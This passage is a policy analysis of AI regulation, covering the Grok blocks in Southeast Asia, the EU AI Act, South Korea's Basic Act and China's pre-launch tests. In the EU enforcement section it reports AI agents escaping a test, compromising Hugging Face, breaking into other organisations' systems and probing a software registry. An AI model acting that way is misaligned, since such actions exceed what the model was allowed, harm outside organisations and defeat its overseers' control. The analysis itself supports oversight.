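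The European Commission opened its investigation only after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The EU also ordered X to keep internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

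X was already supposed to send the EU yearly reports on such risks. Vergnolle found that none of its three reports assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Requiring a company to assess risks evidently achieves little if it can omit its most dangerous product and nobody objects in time.

The EU has since added a rule aimed at the tools themselves. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). Members of the European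 Parliament also complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). It is much too early to call the ban a failure, and unlike the three blocks in Southeast Asia, it is a standing prohibition that covers future image tools as well as Grok.

### Whether ASEAN played a part

There is no sign that the ASEAN guides or any ASEAN body influenced the blocks. The governments cited national laws, and most of the powers they used predated the guides. Malaysia's minister also mentioned the country's Online Safety Act 2025 and similar actions by Indonesia and the Philippines, but The Vibes' account of his statement to parliament contains no reference to ASEAN. The governments would almost certainly have acted the same way if ASEAN had never published a guide.

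ASEAN had an opportunity to act, as its digital ministers met that same month and the Philippines had just become its chair. Brigada News' *DICT says ban on AI chatbot Grok may be lifted* lists the chairmanship and Grok as separate topics at one press briefing by the Philippine digital department. In Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*, the department's secretary, Henry Aguda, is instead quoted offering xAI a national deal: "if you protect the Philippines, we'll unblock that". He added that xAI could then use the Philippines as a reference in other countries.

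That offer may have weakened Indonesia's position, since xAI could point to the Philippines' approval while Indonesia was still asking for proof. In *Grok*, Trajano (2026) warned about this kind of fragmentation and called for shared minimum safeguards. Without an ASEAN treaty, regulators in the three countries could have agreed in a few telephone calls on a single test that Grok had to pass before any of them restored access. The three countries have about 440 million people combined, so xAI would have had more reason to cooperate with them together than with each separately.

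### Data orders and platform directives

Other authorities in the region have taken more targeted action than a block. In November 2025 Thailand's data protection authority ordered the local operator of World to stop scanning people's irises and to delete the data of about 1.2 million people. World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, uses the scans to verify that users are human and not AI systems, and rewards them with cryptocurrency. Thai law generally requires explicit consent for the use of biometric data, and officials objected to offering people cryptocurrency for their scans. The operator suspended the scans but said it had followed the law.

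The Thai case concerned how a company collected data, not what an AI model did with them. But deletion is a more lasting remedy than a temporary block if someone verifies it, because a company that has deleted 1.2 million iris records cannot resume using them once the authority stops monitoring it.

Singapore's police used the Online Criminal Harms Act against impersonation scams, some of which use AI-generated faces or voices. In September 2025 they ordered Meta to take stronger measures, including facial recognition, against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated government officials. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it did not comply by the end of the month. In November the police told Apple and Google to stop scammers from posing as government agencies on the companies' messaging services, and both companies said they would comply.

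These directives specified the required measure and the deadline, and Facebook stayed online throughout. They did not cover the AI tools used to make the fake faces. A fall in reported scams would be the obvious sign of success, but it would be hard to tell how much of it was due to the directives rather than to bank controls and public warnings.

Vietnam has the region's most specific powers over AI, but as of early December 2026 it had issued no known orders or penalties under its AI law. The law was not yet in force at the time of the Grok scandal.

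### What the authorities reacted to

In all these cases, ordinary people and officials could see the harm or risk without technical help, whether it was an undressed photo of a child, a fake video of a minister's colleague or a queue outside an iris scanner. Trajano points out that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines already had the legal powers and the routine for using them, because they had experience of blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales.

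General laws of this kind let the authorities act quickly, but they mostly govern what appears online. They do not require developers to test an image tool before releasing it, report how often it fails, or tell the regulator when the model changes. When the blocks ended, the three governments had xAI's promises and could block Grok again. Little had become compulsory, and MARKETECH APAC's *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions* accurately describes the Philippine agencies as monitoring xAI's "self-regulation measures".

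The blocks may still have made Grok safer. X tightened its limits four days after Indonesia's block, and xAI was in contact with Philippine officials within days of the Philippines' block. But X was also under pressure from Britain, the EU and American officials, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from Southeast Asia. The threat of a second block also has some value, as long as someone keeps testing Grok. Malaysia had gone further and appointed solicitors to start unspecified "legal proceedings", according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026). Fahmi had cited an earlier court case against Telegram as a precedent (Malay Mail, 2026), but no judgment against X over Grok is known.

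### Blocking powers and free speech

Governments can also block chatbots to suppress speech they dislike. Article 19 (2024), a freedom of expression group, criticised Malaysia's plans for social media, arguing that the government was treating "harmful" content as if it were illegal. It also objected that sections 211 and 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act criminalised speech that international standards protect. The MCMC cited section 233 against Grok. An official could try to use the same section against a chatbot that wrote an obscene satire about a minister, and could order a block before any court had considered the case.

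Defenders of the blocks can reply that sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and that making sexual images of adults without their consent harms the people in them. The blocks were also temporary. Only xAI could turn off the image editor without turning off the rest of Grok, so if the company didn't cooperate, a regulator had to choose between blocking all of Grok and letting the abuse continue.

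This is a good defence of the January decisions, at least for the first days, but it doesn't answer the objection to the blocking power itself. Trajano presents the blocks as measures for safety and rights rather than morality. Yet Malaysia's minister also justified his block by citing the country's societal values and its national principles, which include good behaviour and morality, so the next block could rest on those values alone.

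Governments could keep the ability to act quickly while reducing the danger of abuse, such as a ministry blocking a service to suppress satire. A regulator might be allowed to block a service for seven days on its own authority, but would need a judge's approval to extend the order. When it imposed the block, it would have to publish its reasons, identify the illegal output, and state the test that the company must pass to end the block. Under such a rule, Indonesia could still have acted on 10 January, but it would have needed a court's approval from 17 January onwards.

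### The failures that leave no file

Known cases are a poor sample of the harm AI systems do. Grok's images were public, shocking and easy to trace to Grok. By contrast, *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) says that AI already affects Filipinos through hiring and credit scoring, where mistakes are private and look like ordinary decisions.

Malaysia's regulator had recorded only 17 reports and complaints about Grok when the minister spoke to parliament, but each complaint could include an image as proof. If the loan-screening model led the bank to refuse 60 good borrowers a month, or 720 a year, and 17 of them complained, they would look like any other disappointed applicants. There would be no sign that the other 703 had been wrongly refused.

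Harm from AI in health care can also go unnoticed. If a hospital's model gave too little priority to patients who described chest pain in Khmer or Burmese, some would get worse while they waited, and their families would probably blame the illness. Ministers would not address the harm publicly, and it would not appear in any list of AI incidents.

The absence of cases against banks and hospitals is therefore weak evidence either that their models are safe or that regulators have ignored them. Supervision, like the failures, can be private. A central bank that found a biased credit model might tell the lender to correct it without publishing the finding. The public record therefore probably understates both the harm and the enforcement, by an unknown amount.

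Relying on past cases also misleads governments about what to regulate next. A legislator who looked only at those cases would write rules about deepfakes, and might reasonably conclude that regulators can wait for complaints. To find failures that nobody has complained about, a regulator has to look for them, for example by inspecting the loan files of 30 lenders chosen at random each year.

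## What binding regimes in the EU, South Korea and China have achieved

The EU, South Korea and China all have binding laws that require companies to look for faults in at least some AI systems before anyone complains. By December 2026 these laws had produced registrations, documents and official inquiries, but there were no known published measurements of whether the laws reduced harm from AI.

### The EU rules in force

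The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start at different times:

| Rules | Start | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people about AI and marking its output | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
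| High-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the duties of developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model is one of the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

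The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. National authorities enforce most of the other rules, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

### A voluntary code tied to binding duties

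The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the AI Act and show in some other way that it does, whereas a company that ignores the ASEAN guides has no equivalent obligation.

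Signing the code does not prove that a developer complies with the law. Schwab and colleagues explain that only official technical standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exist yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also abolished the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that have not signed it.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, but also to reduce costs for business. According to the Commission's announcement, the resulting amendment, the AI Omnibus, moved the start to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

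The lack of standards is a good argument for the delay, because the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and without a standard a bank and its inspector could reasonably disagree about whether a 2% error rate is appropriate. Civil rights groups objected that the delay left people without protection against systems already in use.

The delay may also have a lasting effect, because a private company's system in use before the start date is generally exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Vietnam, by contrast, sets a deadline for older systems to comply.

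### The loan-screening model in Paris

Suppose the bank opens a branch in Paris and screens loan applications there with the same Californian model. The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It exempts AI that only prepares a human decision, unless the system profiles people, as this one does. The bank therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by having a loan officer sign every refusal, though it might be able to in Vietnam.

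The bank would be both provider and deployer, because it gave a general-purpose model a high-risk use.

| | December 2026 | From 2 December 2027, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Bank as provider | Can obtain the developer's documentation on the model | Manages risks, tests accuracy, assesses conformity itself, registers the system |
| Bank as deployer | Tells applicants when they are dealing with a machine | Oversees and monitors the system, keeps logs, assesses its effect on fundamental rights |
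| Californian developer | Documents the model and assesses large-scale risks if it is advanced enough | No major new duties, unless it sells a finished screening product |
| Refused applicant | Has rights under data protection and consumer credit law | Can ask the bank to explain the AI's role in the decision |

The developer's documentation could help the bank fill in some of the entries it would otherwise have to mark "unknown" in ASEAN's Annex A. If the developer refused to supply it, the bank could complain to the AI Office through a channel opened for companies that build on others' models. However, the documentation need not include an error rate for French payslips, so the bank would still have to measure that itself.

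The nearest EU equivalent to Annex A is the fundamental rights assessment. The bank must complete it before deployment and notify an authority of the results, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Like Annex A, the assessment has no pass mark, but the notification means an official will know that it exists. The Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027.

For now, an applicant in Paris must rely mainly on other EU laws. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a German credit agency, SCHUFA, makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that lenders rely on heavily. If loan officers followed 995 of every 1,000 recommendations, the bank would probably be making automated decisions too, and the applicant could demand that a person review her case. New consumer credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, will also let borrowers ask for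 an explanation and a review when a lender uses automated processing. These laws could help an applicant only if she already suspects a mistake.

### EU enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Officials asked, among other things, how developers protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that they also contacted developers that had not published summaries of their training data.

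In July OpenAI's models escaped a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, how this had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but not two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift forum. In the other, outside researchers said that its agents had tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a software registry, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require reporting, so OpenAI may have concluded that it did not have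 to report these two. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) similarly warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

It is also unclear how far the EU's powers extend to models still in testing, which can break into a company's servers before they are released. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, called the act "product legislation", built around placing products on the market.

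A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, the EU was not known to have done so or to have fined any developer under its rules for general-purpose models. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is enough to read the companies' answers and probably test a few models, but not to check every claim. An open letter that Uuk describes therefore asks the EU to get better at verifying what developers declare about themselves.

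### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties are:

- Transparency: companies must tell users about generative and "high-impact" AI, and label generated content.
- High-impact AI: companies must manage risks, protect users and provide human oversight in fields such as health care, hiring and lending.
- The largest models: developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.
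- Foreign companies: those above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea.

Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, only the EU and South Korea had general laws in force that require AI providers to assess large-scale risks. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a leading developer. The science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest would come in late January 2027. As of early December, no fines or published figures on safety were known.

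South Korea's best-known action against an AI service came under its data protection law rather than its AI law. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended downloads of its chatbot in South Korea after the data protection authority found problems with how the company handled personal data. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

### China's tests before launch

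China has the strictest checks before launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025.

A technical standard from 2024 describes the test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including discrimination, violations of privacy and content contrary to "core socialist values". Formally, companies can choose whether to follow the standard, but regulators use it when they decide on registration. The main pass marks are:

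1. On a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse.
3. It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it should answer.

This is much more exact than anything in the ASEAN guides or Vietnam's law, and the third mark stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. But a high score partly reflects political censorship. A model could score higher by refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square while giving the same advice on chest pain. The regulator does not routinely publish the scores or the number of services it has rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a score reflects safety and how much reflects censorship.

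Since September 2025 China has also required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts, and the removal of 960,000 pieces of content. These figures show that enforcement was active, but not how much harmful content remained or how much of the removed content was merely unwelcome to the government.

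### Singapore among its peers

Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions' rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Singapore, the only ASEAN member included, is one of 11 jurisdictions with something on all four. Singapore, the EU, Japan and Kenya are the only ones whose strongest text on each subject covers AI across the economy.

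Singapore is weaker on legal force. Only the EU has binding law on all four subjects. The EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have binding provisions on risk assessment, but Singapore does not. Singapore therefore resembles Japan more than South Korea, since it has written about most of the problem but leaves much of the response to companies.

The mapping records what texts require rather than what happens in practice, so it does not account for Singapore's experienced bank inspectors. A ranking based on how often officials test a lender's model might put Singapore much higher. The mapping's categories also come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete.

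### Activity and safety

The three regimes have produced more evidence of compliance activity than of safety:

| | Activity on record | Published evidence that models became safer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Dozens of requests for information, at least one incident report, more than 180 signatories of a code on labelling AI content | None known |
| South Korea | Decree and guidance, no known fines | None known |
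| China | More than 700 registered services, action against more than 3,500 products | Private test scores, none routinely published |

The activity could still lead to safer models. An engineer who has to document how a model fails may discover a fault and fix it. Researchers could check this by repeating the 2025 grading of developers' safety frameworks. If scores rose clearly more among signatories of the EU code than among other developers, that would suggest the duty had improved the signatories' plans, though not necessarily their models.

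The clearest effect of binding regimes on what users can do is that companies withhold some products. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its US release. Meta paused the EU launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 and released a limited version nine months later. The main obstacle in both cases was data protection law. Delaying a chatbot protects users from its bad medical advice but also deprives them of its good advice, and it adds little lasting safety if the company then launches the same product.

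### Whether safeguards reach Southeast Asia

People in ASEAN countries could benefit from a foreign law if developers ship the same model everywhere. Data protection offers a precedent. In Christoph's account, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, companies rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the EU and then had no economic reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. Christoph doubts that AI will follow this pattern, because companies need to vary only the documents from market to market. The exception Christoph makes is for the most advanced general-purpose models, where the required safeguards may change the model itself.

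In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Before returning in late April, the company gave users worldwide, including those in the Philippines, a switch to keep their conversations out of its training data, although it might have introduced this anyway. It also added an age check specifically for users in Italy.

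China provides stronger evidence of spillover. Chinese developers train their models to refuse some political requests, and some of these refusals remain when a company abroad runs the model on its own servers. AI Singapore has built a version of its SEA-LION model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so such refusals could reach users throughout the region unless later training removes them. Useful safeguards, such as those against fraud, could spread the same way.

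Other safeguards apply only in some countries. In January 2026, X said it would block Grok from making images of real people in revealing clothes, but only in places where such images were illegal. Such a safeguard protects people only where the law prohibits the images and the company recognises this.

Language differences may limit how much the EU's rules improve safety in Southeast Asia, even when the same model is deployed in both regions. None of the EU's 24 official languages is from Southeast Asia, so a developer could satisfy EU regulators without testing its safeguards in a language such as Khmer.

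Some models have also become safer without enforceable EU duties. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost equally safe in English and Southeast Asian languages on general prompts, and they came out before the duties for general-purpose models applied in August 2025. Their developers may have been preparing for those duties, but commercial reasons could explain the small gap just as well.

Customers in Southeast Asia may find it easier to reuse a developer's documentation than its safeguards. Kashyap suggests that banks and hospitals in the region use the EU code's documentation template when they question suppliers. A developer that has already completed the template for a French customer could easily send a copy to one in Bangkok, although no EU law would require it to.

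### What binding law costs

The most common objection is cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and then about €71,400 a year to maintain it. That annual cost is about €0.71 per application for a lender with 100,000 applications a year but about €71 for one with 1,000, so the law could protect large lenders from small competitors.

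Many companies already do some of the work that binding AI rules require. Banks already have to manage their models, and the AI Act lets them meet much of its quality management requirement by following existing financial rules. The EU also caps fines for small companies at the lower of the Act's two maximum amounts. These measures help, but small companies still have to pay for their own tests and lawyers.

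Companies also complain about uncertainty. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In a survey of South Korean AI start-ups that December, only about 2% said they had a proper plan for complying with the new law. Both complaints have some merit, since the EU's standards were late and South Korea completed its detailed rules shortly before they took effect. But postponement also creates uncertainty, because a hospital that spent money to be ready by August 2026 now has to wait to learn which standards it must meet.

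Another objection is that the law may be expensive and still fail to control the most important companies. Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers EU enforcement against leading developers politically fragile. The Trump administration has opposed the EU's regulation of American technology companies, and the Commission may hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use. Defenders of the law can point to the requests for information, which started within weeks and went to the largest developers. It is still unknown whether the EU would go further.

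Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin whom Soares interviewed, calls market restrictions one of the act's strongest tools, but says a developer could get around them by saying it had shut down the dangerous model and was using another. He suggests that regulators specify safeguards in advance, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. This would cost less than a recall and would also protect people outside the EU.

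### Why comparing countries cannot isolate the law's effect

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety, because a good law should increase reporting. Suppose the EU and a country without an AI law each have 100 serious incidents a year. Companies report 60% of them in the EU and 20% in the other country, so the EU appears to have three times as many. Even if the law prevented 20 of the EU's incidents, companies there would still report 48, more than twice as many as in the other country.

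Governments that adopt AI laws also differ from those that don't in other ways. The EU had experienced regulators, wealthy companies and strict data protection law before it had an AI Act. If banks in Paris misread fewer applications than banks in Phnom Penh, any of these could be the reason, or it could be that most models work better in French than in Khmer. Chinese authorities closely controlled online content before they began to register AI services.

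A law's effect is also hard to date. Developers knew the main EU duties in 2024, signed the code in 2025 and came under enforcement in 2026. Models improved quickly everywhere during those years. Comparing 2023 with 2026 would therefore count progress that had other causes as an effect of the law, and starting a study in August 2026 would miss whatever companies had done to prepare.

Spillover causes the opposite error, as it could in a comparison of Vietnam with Indonesia. If a developer made its model safer worldwide to comply with EU rules, a comparison of the model's safety in France and Thailand would not show the improvement.
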